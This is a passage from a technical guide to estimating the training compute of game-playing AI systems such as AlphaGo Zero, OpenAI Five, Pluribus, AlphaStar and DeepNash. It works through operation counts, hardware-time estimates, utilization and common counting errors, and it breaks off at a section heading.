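Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In the 40-day run, the program stored positions it had already evaluated in a transposition table, so it could look up a repeat instead of running the network again. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the KataGo paper, deducted 20 percent for such repeats when estimating another program's evaluations. The same deduction here would lower the estimate to 2.6 × 10^23. Simulations that reach the end of a game also need no forward pass, because the rules determine the winner.

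The 40-day run's larger network needs twice as much compute per evaluation as the three-day run's. To run 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, one TPU would have to perform 135 trillion operations per second, well above its peak. DeepMind must have used more time per move, more chips per search or fewer evaluations. More time or more chips seems likelier, because the estimated daily totals for self-play are similar, at 9.2 × 10^21 operations for the three-day run and 8.2 × 10^21 for the 40-day run. The same machines could have done both runs by taking twice as long over each move in the longer one.

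Most of these corrections lower the total. Self-play in the 40-day run comes to about 0.9 × 10^23 operations with 150 moves a game, a 20 percent saving from cached positions, and half of every tree reused. With 300 moves and no savings, it comes to 4.7 × 10^23. A figure between 2 and 3 × 10^23 is probably more accurate than 3.3 × 10^23, but the uncorrected count is easier to reproduce, and the difference is small compared with the factor of 12 between the two runs.

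### Published totals and AlphaGo Master

OpenAI's 2018 analysis gives no figure for AlphaGo Zero, but it describes a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet. Multiplying that by its two estimates for AlexNet gives about 1,600 to 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.4 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is a little under half of the self-play count and about five times too large for the three-day run, so OpenAI must have meant the longer run.

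OpenAI didn't publish its calculation, so any explanation for the gap is a guess. Halving the number of new evaluations to allow for tree reuse would nearly close it, and so would counting each multiply-add as one operation, although OpenAI's stated method counts it as two. The ratio of 300,000 is also a round number, so rounding may explain part of the gap. The gap is within the margin of error OpenAI aimed for, a factor of two to three.

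Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any model before them. The AlphaGo Zero entry must also refer to the 40-day run. Other totals labelled "AlphaGo Zero" may cover a different run, so it is worth checking which one before comparing them with anything else.

AlphaGo Master is the version that beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It has no paper of its own, so estimates of its training compute have to rely on details of AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write that Master used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search as Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-written features. In a footnote, Silver, Hubert and colleagues add that Master and Zero both trained for "100 times this length of time".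 This apparently refers to the eight hours AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Master would then have trained for about 33 days, which is reasonably close to the 40 days known for Zero.

If Master computed at the same rate as Zero, 33 days would come to about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. One early public dataset put Master at about half of Zero's total, or roughly 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither estimate is based on a known number of games or network size, so Master's total is far less certain than Zero's. The evidence supports little more than a total somewhere above 10^23 FLOP.

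### AlphaZero's apparent saving

AlphaZero dropped the evaluation games and updated one network continually. Assuming 146 moves per game, the number its hardware had time to compute, self-play in Go comes to 4.1 × 10^22 operations and learning comes to about 1.4 × 10^20. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, which took nine hours, and shogi, which took 12. Judging by chip-hours, the total for all three games would be about 1.6 times the figure for Go.

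In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used OpenAI's earlier totals, in which AlphaZero took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. That implies about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaZero, close to the count above. They also concluded that AlphaZero needed eight times less compute to match AlphaGo Zero's strength.

The second conclusion is doubtful. Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaZero against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which it beat by 60 games to 40. OpenAI's compute total is for the 40-day version, a much stronger player. If the eightfold saving rests on that match, it takes AlphaGo Zero's strength from the three-day run and its compute from the 40-day run. AlphaZero's full training in Go used more compute than the three-day run.

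### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Other groups later repeated the work and reported their hardware, which makes their runs easier to estimate. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) gives the training time as two weeks. Wu puts it at 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years, and explains that the full run lasted about 16 days but Facebook chose its final model from slightly before the end. Under the reproduction test, only the training that led to the chosen model counts. Including the rest of the run would raise the estimate by nearly a fifth.

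The V100 peaks at 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 33 percent utilization, 74 GPU-years comes to about 10^23 FLOP. This assumes that Facebook used the chip's fast 16-bit mode throughout, and the true figure could be several times lower if it didn't.

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's strength after 19 days on about 27 of the same GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Since both programs used the same chip, the roughly 50-fold difference doesn't depend on the peak speed, though it would shift if one of them used its chips more efficiently. Wu attributes the saving to many changes, and several of them reduce the compute needed for self-play directly:

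- KataGo ran a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest. For most of the run, the limits were 1,000 and 200 positions, an average of 400 per move.
- It started with a small network and moved to larger ones in three steps. A forward pass through the first takes less than a twentieth of the compute of a pass through the last, which has about the same size as AlphaZero's.
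- The network also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point of the board, so each game taught it more than a bare win or loss.

These changes reduce KataGo's training compute but make its operations harder to count. The number of operations per forward pass varied during the run, some games used smaller boards, and the search limit includes positions kept from earlier moves. Estimating from chip-time is simpler and gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, under the same assumptions as for ELF OpenGo.

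| Run | Chips | Time | Chip-years | Rough compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day | about 2,000 TPUs | 3 days | 16 | 3 × 10^22 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 | 4 × 10^22 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 13–14 days | 74 | 10^23 |
| KataGo | about 27 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 | 2 × 10^21 |

For the two DeepMind programs, the chip-years in the table cover only self-play. Wu gives a higher figure for AlphaZero, 41 TPU-years, or three days on 5,000 chips instead of 34 hours. Combining Wu's chip-time with the game count from Silver, Hubert and colleagues would give a misleadingly low utilization.

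Costs have kept falling since KataGo. Jang estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Jang built the Go program *AutoGo* (2026) with the help of AI coding agents on a small group of GPU machines. It wins 77 percent of its games against a recent release of KataGo.

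## Estimating from hardware and training time: OpenAI Five and the poker programs

Operation counting works well for AlphaGo Zero because its network kept the same architecture throughout each run and DeepMind published the number of games. It is harder for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI changed the network, the hardware and the version of the game during training. The poker program Pluribus built its main strategy in a table, without a neural network. For systems like these, an outsider usually has to estimate compute from the hardware and training time.

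A system that learns by playing tends to run on several groups of machines, so the estimator applies the hardware formula to each group and adds the results:

1. Find the number and type of chips in each group, and how long they ran.
2. Separate the learner's chips from the actors' chips, and both from the processors that run the game.
3. Choose the number format, because it determines the peak speed. Epoch AI notes that developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019. A wrong guess can be expensive: for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100 GPU, the unreported format could change the estimate fourfold.
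4. Choose a utilization for each group. OpenAI's defaults of 33 percent for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs are a starting point when nothing better is known.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes. OpenAI Five controlled each hero on its team with a copy of the same network, which chose an action 7.5 times per second of game time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes three main groups of machines: CPUs that ran the games, a pool of GPUs that chose the moves, and a second pool of GPUs, the optimizers, that updated the network.

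"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that training OpenAI Five up to the championship match took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. OpenAI could count the operations because it had the code. For each stretch of training between major changes, the team used a software profiler to count the operations in one update on one GPU, then multiplied by the number of GPUs and updates. The figure covers only the optimizers.

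OpenAI's count gives the answer for one group of machines, so it can serve as a test of the hardware method. The best run to test is Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match, using the final network and game version. Rerun had 512 optimizer GPUs throughout, whereas the number for OpenAI Five varied between 480 and 1,536. Stooke and Abbeel list P100 GPUs for an earlier stage of the project. If Rerun used them too, each had a peak of about 9.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 18.7 × 10^12 with 16-bit numbers. Rerun lasted 55 days, so at 33 percent utilization:

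32-bit: 512 × 55 days × 0.0093 × 0.33 = 86 petaflop/s-days

16-bit: 512 × 55 days × 0.0187 × 0.33 = 174 petaflop/s-days

Berner and colleagues count 150 ± 5, so both estimates are within a factor of two of theirs. A count of 150 would mean the optimizers ran at 57 percent of their 32-bit peak or 28 percent of their 16-bit peak.

The 55-day figure assumes that Rerun ended on July 12, 2019. Berner and colleagues give that date in one place and June 12 in another, but July must be correct because they also write that Rerun took two months and list a change of settings on day 42. Finishing by June 12 would also have required 11.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s from each GPU, more than the 32-bit peak.

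A rough operation count also gives a fairly close figure. In its first 42 days, Rerun completed 54,000 rounds of 32 updates, each on 983,040 time steps with five heroes per step. At 6 FLOP per hero per step for each of the network's 159 million parameters, that is about 94 petaflop/s-days, or 123 if the run kept the same pace for 55 days. The true figure should be higher, because the network applies some of its weights separately to every unit on the map, while this calculation counts each weight only once per hero per step.

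### What the 770 petaflop/s-days leave out

According to Berner and colleagues, the optimizers accounted for only about 30 percent of the money spent on the run. The GPUs that chose moves took another 30 percent, the CPUs that ran the games 30 percent, and controllers, evaluation games and other overhead the last 10 percent.

The shortcut s / (3r) gives the compute for choosing moves, where s is the compute for learning and r is the average number of times each decision was used in training. The network made one forward pass per decision. OpenAI aimed to use each decision about once, because in its early tests, using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With that reuse, choosing moves took about a third as much compute as learning, or roughly 260 petaflop/s-days. The actual reuse varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the relative speeds of the machines changed. A reuse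 of 0.8 would give 320 petaflop/s-days, and 2.7 would give 95.

The amount of play provides a separate check on the estimate of 260 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI (2019) announced after the match that the agent had experienced about 45,000 years of Dota 2, including 10,000 by The International, the tournament it lost in August 2018. Its network had about 44 million parameters until just after that tournament and about 157 million afterward. At 7.5 decisions per second and 2 FLOP per parameter per decision, the play comes to about 160 petaflop/s-days if a year covers one team's five heroes and 325 if it covers both teams. The estimate lies between these two figures.

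For the CPUs that ran the game, the estimator needs a peak speed per core. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists a machine with 1,728 cores of a common server chip, the Intel Xeon E5-2695 v4, at 58.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 33.6 × 10^9 per core. Rerun used 51,200 CPUs and OpenAI Five between 80,000 and 172,800. If each was one such core running at 17 percent:

| Petaflop/s-days | Rerun | OpenAI Five |
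|---|---|---|
| Learning (OpenAI's count) | 150 | 770 |
| Choosing moves | about 50 | about 260 |
| Running the game | up to 16 | up to 80–180 |

The compute estimates for running the game are probably too high. Game code consists largely of comparisons and bookkeeping, which use little of a chip's floating-point capacity. Cloud companies also often count each core as two CPUs, and if the CPUs were counted that way here, the estimates should be halved.

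OpenAI Five used about 1,030 petaflop/s-days, or 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP, for learning and acting together. This is the figure to compare with AlphaGo Zero's total, which also includes choosing moves. The published figure of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only learning and is about a quarter lower. Counting only learning would lower AlphaGo Zero's total by a far larger fraction.

### Surgery

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, and in that time OpenAI made more than twenty major changes to the network or the game. Restarting after each change would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the trained weights into the changed network, a procedure it called surgery. For example, when the team added a new input, it set the connecting weights to zero. The network then played exactly as before, and could gradually learn to use the new input with further training.

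It is hard to say which compute belongs to the final agent, because much of the run was spent on older versions of the game, a smaller network, or settings that OpenAI later abandoned. Some of the counted updates did not change the network, because OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for several hours after each surgery while other parts of the system adjusted. Across twenty surgeries, those hours may add up to a few percent of the run.

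Berner and colleagues point out that the usual convention gives a different total depending on whether a team performs surgery or starts again from scratch. If a team makes that choice after five months, it has used the same compute so far either way, but restarting removes those five months from the total. They conclude that readers should take the figure for OpenAI Five "with a large grain of salt", though not the one for Rerun.

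Rerun used about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI Five and won over 98 percent of its games against the final version. Its compute is the better estimate of what a team needs to reach that level once it knows the training setup. But OpenAI could not have run it in 2018, because it worked out that setup during the longer run. For the agent that beat the champions, 770 petaflop/s-days remains the right figure for learning compute, since anyone repeating that run would have to go through the same sequence of changes. A dataset should list the two runs separately.

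Both totals also reflect how quickly OpenAI wanted results. Rerun's batches were eight times larger than those in the team's small experiments. Early in training, the larger batches made learning only about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same skill took roughly three times as much compute. Berner and colleagues suspect the penalty shrinks later in training, when the problem gets harder.

### Pluribus and Libratus

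Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that its training took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and would cost about $144 at cloud prices. They don't name the server's chip, but the Livermore figure is a reasonable stand-in:

12,400 × 3,600 seconds × 33.6 × 10^9 × 0.17 = 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP

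This estimate is about half the compute used to train AlexNet and around 1/260,000 of OpenAI's figure for OpenAI Five. The peak speed used here is for 64-bit numbers, and it would be twice as high for 32-bit numbers.

Libratus, which beat four professionals at the two-player version in January 2017, used about 15 million core-hours to develop its strategy, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built both programs. The same conversion gives 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1,200 times as much as for Pluribus.

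Other published figures for Libratus are higher. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* gives 19 million core-hours for calculating the strategy. Communications of the ACM gives 25 million, but that includes the 20-day match and the nights between sessions, when Libratus worked out responses to bets its opponents had used. The match and overnight work can explain only a small part of the difference, since 1,400 cores running continuously for 20 days would use under 0.7 million core-hours. The lower figure is the best one for the program that entered the match. An estimate for the program at the end of the match should also count the overnight work as training, because it changed the strategy. Even with 25 million core-hours, the estimate rises only to 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

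DeepStack, another two-player poker program from the same period, used more than one million core-hours, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. That converts to at least 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Is FLOP a fair unit for poker programs?

Pluribus and Libratus both learned through counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play. The program plays a hand against itself, then reviews one player's decisions and works out what each alternative action would have earned. It compares each result with the average for its current strategy and adds the difference to that action's running total, called the regret. In later hands it picks actions with higher regret more often, and its average strategy gradually improves. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus kept its table of regrets manageable by treating similar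 hands as identical. In the last betting round, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million groups.

Updating a table takes little arithmetic. With five possible actions, calculating the average, the new regrets and the new probabilities requires perhaps 30 operations. With 14 actions, the most that Pluribus considered, it requires fewer than 100. But the table is much too large for the processor's fast memory, and fetching an entry from main memory can take around 100 nanoseconds, long enough for a core at peak speed to perform over 3,000 operations. If every update waits for one such fetch, utilization is between 1 and 3 percent instead of 17 percent, and the estimate for Pluribus falls to between 1.5 and 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP. This calculation is rough because some entries will already be in fast memory and others will need several fetches.

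FLOP is therefore a poor unit for this method. Core-hours and memory describe the run better and should be recorded alongside any FLOP figure. Converting core-hours to FLOP is still good enough for some comparisons. Pluribus and Libratus used the same method on the same kind of processor, so errors in utilization largely cancel when the two are compared. Pluribus is also so far below OpenAI Five that an error of a factor of ten or twenty wouldn't change the conclusion. Such an error would matter in a comparison with AlexNet, because the estimates for Pluribus and AlexNet differ only by a factor of two.

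### Why utilization can be much lower than for language models

Epoch AI gives its range of 30 to 50 percent as typical for language modelling. Language models keep chips busy because they perform large matrix multiplications on text that is already available. A small network that learns from a simulator may have neither advantage.

DQN, the early Atari system, is an example of very low utilization. Its 5 million updates took about 50 hours and 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP, an average of 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If its GPU was similar to the GTX 580 used for AlexNet, utilization was about 1 percent, and a hardware estimate that assumed the usual 33 percent would be 28 times too high. At full speed, that chip could have done the arithmetic for one update in 0.4 milliseconds, but each update took 36 milliseconds on average because the program also had to run the emulator, choose moves one at a time, and transfer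 data.

Better engineering can recover much of this loss. Accel RL collected screens from many games and processed them in one batch. Stooke and Abbeel report that its version of DQN trained on 30,000 frames per second per GPU, compared with 1,800 for the original, though newer chips explain part of the gain. They also describe how a team with a large cluster can match the number of CPU cores to the learner's speed so that the learner isn't idle.

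In Rerun, the two pools of GPUs seem to have had different utilization. Each pool had 512 GPUs, but choosing moves took only about a third as many operations as learning, so the GPUs that chose moves must have run at about 19 percent of their 32-bit peak, compared with 57 percent for the optimizers. One likely reason is batch size. The GPUs that chose moves processed about 60 observations at a time and had to return actions promptly so that the games could continue, while each optimizer processed 1,920 time steps per update. Applying the optimizers' utilization to all 1,024 GPUs would give 300 petaflop/s-days instead of about 200.

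| System and task | Chips | Derived utilization |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, whole training loop | one GPU | about 1% |
| Rerun, choosing moves | 512 GPUs | 19% (32-bit) or 10% (16-bit) |
| Rerun, learning | 512 GPUs | 57% (32-bit) or 28% (16-bit) |
| AlphaGo Zero, self-play | about 2,000 TPUs | about 58% |

These figures come from dividing operation counts by peak speeds, so they are subject to the uncertainty in both. Gleeson and colleagues measured Minigo directly and confirmed that utilization can be very low even with tree search. AlphaGo Zero probably had much higher utilization because its large network kept each chip busy.

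No single default utilization rate fits this range. For a large run with a separate pool of learner GPUs, 30 to 50 percent is a reasonable guess for the learners, and the actors' rate should be lower. For a small network on one machine, counting operations is better where possible, since assuming 33 percent could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

### Common errors

- Confusing chips with cores, boards or whole computers. For its match, Libratus used 50 nodes according to Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, 100 CPUs according to Brown and Sandholm, and 1,400 cores according to Carnegie Mellon University. All three are right, because each node has two CPUs with 14 cores each. Reading "100 CPUs" as 100 cores would make an estimate 14 times too low. Nvidia's K80 is a board with two GPU chips, and the peak of 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s that OpenAI used is for the whole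 board. Estimates for DeepMind's AlphaStar face a similar ambiguity about its TPUs.
- Leaving out the actors' machines. Papers often give the learner's hardware most prominently, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo Zero.
- Using calendar time that includes pauses. OpenAI Five's run lasted ten months, but restarts and reversals left only 180 days of training. The amount of play confirms this, since 45,000 years at OpenAI's average of 250 years per day is exactly 180 days. Using 300 days would make the estimate 1.7 times too high.
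- Applying an early description to the whole run. Before the 2018 tournament, OpenAI described a system with 256 GPUs. Using that number for all 180 days, with 32-bit P100s at 33 percent, gives 141 petaflop/s-days, less than a fifth of OpenAI's own count.
- Treating shares of cost as shares of compute. Since the optimizers took 30 percent of OpenAI Five's budget, it is tempting to divide 770 by 0.3 and get about 2,600 petaflop/s-days. But a dollar spent on CPUs buys far fewer floating-point operations than a dollar spent on GPUs.
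- Copying a misprint. Fortune (2019) reported 128,400 core-hours for Pluribus, ten times too many. Multiplying 64 cores by eight days gives 12,288, which is enough to find the mistake.

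## Adding up several agents: AlphaStar's league and other populations

OpenAI Five played five heroes at once, but a single network controlled all of them, so only one network had to be trained. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, was trained in a league, a set of agents that trained together as one another's opponents. Anyone estimating AlphaStar's training compute also has to decide how many agents to count, and that choice can change the total by a factor of twelve.

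### What multiplies

A system can have many agents in three quite different ways:

| Arrangement | Forward passes to choose moves | Learners | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network controls several players | One per player per step | One | OpenAI Five, hide-and-seek, DeepNash |
| Several networks train together | One per player per step | One per network | AlphaStar, Capture the Flag |
| A population trains and the developer keeps one agent | One per step for every member | One per member | Population-based training |

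When players share a network, adding players still increases the single learner's computation, because every player's decisions can become training examples. Teams of language-model agents that run on the same weights also belong in the first row.

The unit of experience matters as much as the number of networks. A game step is one tick of the game, while an agent step is one decision by one player, so a game step with four active players contains four agent steps. Papers often use just "steps" or "frames", which leaves the unit unclear.

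*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, using the default network of 1.6 million parameters, needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach the fourth stage of skill. Dividing frames by episodes gives about 240, a round number that suggests the frames are game steps rather than steps summed over the players. At 8 FLOP per parameter per frame (2 for choosing a move and 6 for learning from it once), training took about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per player, or 1.6 × 10^18 for two hiders and two seekers. The true figure is probably higher, since the learner may have used each decision more than once.

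The total also depends on how much of the training the estimator counts. In one later strategy, the seekers fetch a box to get around ramps that the hiders have locked. This strategy appeared only after 380 million episodes, nearly three times as many.

### AlphaStar's 32 TPUs

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that the league had 12 agents and that each trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. A third-generation board holds four chips with two cores each, and "TPU" can mean the board or the chip. The usual peak speeds are 420 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a board and 123 × 10^12 for a chip. At 33 percent utilization:

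boards: 12 × 32 × 44 days × 86,400 × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

chips: 12 × 32 × 44 days × 86,400 × 123 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

(Four chips at 123 would make 492, so the two peak figures don't quite match. Using 492 for the board gives 2.4 × 10^23.)

Outsiders have published estimates based on both chips and boards. alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, assumed boards and got 2.02 × 10^23. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI replied that the correct figure was 6 × 10^22 and that the calculation had confused chips with boards. An example in Epoch AI's documentation also treats "128 TPUv3 instances" as 128 chips.

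The methods section of the AlphaStar paper supports reading the 32 TPUs per agent as eight-core boards. For each agent, Vinyals and colleagues list 16 actor tasks, each on "a TPU v3 device with eight TPU cores", and a learner with 128 cores, equivalent to another 16 devices, for a total of 32. If the 32 TPUs were chips, each agent would have had 64 cores in total, half of what the learner alone used. A database entry of about 6 × 10^22 should therefore be multiplied by 3.4.

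The same slip can be harmless in a cost estimate. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the hardware as 32 chips per agent but applies the $8 hourly price of an eight-core board. Its total of $3.24 million for all 12 agents is correct for 32 boards per agent. Pricing 32 chips per agent at a quarter of the board rate would have given about $0.8 million.

### Twelve agents or 900

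Vinyals and colleagues also write that league training created almost 900 distinct players. These are frozen copies, which served as opponents but did not learn further. Each main agent, for example, added a copy of itself to the league every 2 billion steps. Reading 900 as the number of agents in training would multiply the estimate by 75, to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

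A calculation quoted in the comments on alexlyzhov's post seems to contain that mistake. It covered the earlier version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind (2019) announced that January, and used 600 agents, 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent and 50 percent utilization, for a total of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. In reply, alexlyzhov suggested that the 600 were successive versions sharing the 14 days. If only one version trained at a time, the total would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP, 600 times less. The true total is probably between the two, since a league normally trains several agents at once.

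The copies can be used to check the final version's training time. The fortieth copy of a main agent appeared on day 20. At 2 billion steps per copy, that is about 46,000 steps per second, close to the learner speed of about 50,000 that Vinyals and colleagues report, so the run had few long pauses, unlike OpenAI Five's. At 46,000 steps per second, the scheduled copies from all 12 agents would total about 920 over 44 days, which fits "almost 900".

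### How hard the TPUs worked

The estimate of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP assumes that all 32 boards ran at 33 percent utilization, which is doubtful for the 16 actor boards that chose moves. The learner used each stretch of play twice, so choosing one player's moves took about a sixth as much compute as learning from them, or a third if the same boards also ran the opponent. The actors also needed only 55 million of the network's 139 million weights, which lowers their share of the compute further. If the learners ran at 33 percent, the actors can't have run at more than about 11 percent, and the total is closer to 1.2 to 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP.

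The 33 percent utilization figure for the learners is still a guess. At 6 FLOP per weight per step, learning across the league comes to only 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. To reach 33 percent utilization, the network would have to use each weight about 53 times per step on average. This is possible because the network applies some of the same weights to every visible unit and every part of the map, but the parameter count isn't enough to confirm it. A layer-by-layer count from the paper's supplementary data would be a better test.

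Two other parts of the training add little to the total. Vinyals and colleagues ran the matches on the equivalent of 4,200 processor cores per agent. At the speed per core used for OpenAI Five, that adds about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or half a percent. AlphaStar also learned from 971,000 human games before the league began. If each game supplied 4,000 examples, one pass through them would be 0.2 percent of the league's 2.3 trillion steps.

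Comparisons with other systems need care because published compute figures don't always include acting. Epoch AI's table of large training clusters lists AlphaZero with 5,064 chips but only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which is roughly the compute used for learning, although about 5,000 of the chips generated games. The hardware estimate for AlphaStar includes both learning and acting.

### The whole league or one agent

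All 12 agents trained on the same amount of hardware for the same time, so each accounts for a twelfth of the total, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP on the simple estimate. DeepMind entered three of them, the main agents for StarCraft's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), in ranked online play. It trained the other nine, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

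The argument for counting every agent's compute is that the main agents learned by playing against the league. They played 35 percent of their games against current main agents, 50 percent against past players from the whole league, and the rest mostly against past players that still beat them. In a smaller experiment on one map with one race, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the exploiters helped. The main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1,540 when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Repeating the published method would also require training all 12 agents.

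On the other side, some of those opponents were also products. The Terran agent helped to train the Protoss agent, but DeepMind would have wanted a Terran agent anyway, so charging the whole league to Protoss seems unfair. It would also triple the total if a database gave each race its own row. One could charge only the main agents, which gives 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or divide the league equally among the three, which gives 6.7 × 10^22. (Both are confusingly close to the estimate that mistakes boards for chips.)

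It is better to count the whole league once, in a single entry. There is no known way to train the published Protoss agent with a third of the league's compute, so dividing the total gives figures that are too low. Counting the whole league is also consistent with how AlphaGo Zero is treated, since its total includes the moves of both sides in every game. One twelfth of the league total is still worth recording as the compute spent on one network, for anyone studying how performance depends on the training of a single agent. An entry could read "12 agents trained, three evaluated, 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP for the league".

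### When the developer keeps the best

In population-based training, members with different settings train in parallel, and weak ones periodically copy the weights and settings of strong ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) used populations of 10 to 80 for its reinforcement learning experiments. Under one of its rules, a member in the bottom 20 percent copied one from the top 20 percent. All members count toward the compute estimate because the copying is an automatic search, as in Neural Architecture Search. The argument about opponents doesn't apply here, since the members don't have to play each other.

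If the members train at the same pace, the winner's history contains only one member's worth of training, because each copy continues from the point its parent had reached. For a population of 80, counting the whole population therefore gives an estimate 80 times larger than counting only the winner's history.

The 30 Capture the Flag agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) combine both arrangements, so by either argument the total should include all of them.

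*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) trained 32 agents to control simulated bodies. The longest experiments ran for 3 billion steps and took about 30 hours on two A100 GPUs. The software ran at about a million steps per second, which gives 108 billion steps in 30 hours, or about 3.4 billion per agent, so the 3 billion figure must be per agent. Treating it as the total would make a compute estimate 32 times too low.

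An A100 has a peak of 19.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the whole population can't have used more than 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP unless the program used the chip's faster matrix modes. That limit includes the simulator, which also ran on the GPUs.

### XLand

DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional world that generates a huge variety of games for its agents to learn. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that each agent trained on 8 third-generation TPUs and processed about 50,000 agent steps per second. There were five generations, each a population of agents, but the paper's main description doesn't give the population size. Outsiders estimating the run's compute guessed from a dozen to 30 agents and disagreed about whether "TPU" meant a chip or a board. The best clue is an experiment that replaced population-based training with "a simple sweep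 across 8 agents", which suggests that the populations also had eight.

For the last generation, the researchers saved 13 copies of an agent at intervals of 10 billion steps, so it trained for at least 120 billion steps, or 28 days. The paper also describes the network in enough detail to estimate its operation count. Most of the arithmetic is in the layers that process a 72 × 96 image. If these layers halve the image's width and height at each of three stages, as such networks usually do, a forward pass takes about 50 million multiply-adds, or 10^8 FLOP. If each step takes one forward pass for acting and the equivalent of three for learning, each agent used about 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

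| Last generation (FLOP) | 8 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 4 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Hardware at 33%, TPU means chip | 6 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Hardware at 33%, TPU means board | 2.1 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 |

The two estimates differ by at least a factor of 16, mostly because of utilization. The operation count implies that the TPUs ran at about 2 percent of their peak if they were chips and 0.6 percent if they were boards. The count omits some compute, such as the other players' moves and the trial games used to select training tasks (ten per policy for each proposed task), but these would have to multiply the compute for acting many times over to close the gap. The operation count is the better estimate here, and it doesn't depend on whether the TPUs were chips or boards. The population size remains unknown.

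Epoch AI's rule excludes tuning runs, so an estimator following it would count one agent for the sweep and eight for the population, though both need about the same compute.

### DeepNash

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, used a single network for both sides by rotating the board for one of them. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists 1,024 TPU "nodes", 768 for learning and 256 for acting. The parts that describe training don't give its duration, which the hardware method requires to estimate compute.

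Counting operations gets further. Training took 7.21 million updates of 768 games each, or 5.5 billion games. The unit needs care again, because the network runs once per action and a move consists of two actions, choosing a piece and choosing where it goes. Each side also places 40 pieces before play begins. A game of 400 moves would therefore have 880 actions. The published layers put a forward pass at very roughly 10^9 FLOP. The learner makes two forward passes and one backward pass over each game, so with acting, an action takes the equivalent of five forward passes:

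5.5 × 10^9 games × 880 actions × 5 × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The figure of 400 moves is an assumption, and the total is nearly proportional to it. The learner also pads short games to the length of the longest in its batch, so even the true average number of moves would give too low a total. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The count already includes both players' actions, so doubling it for two players would count every action twice.

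### Counting inherited training once

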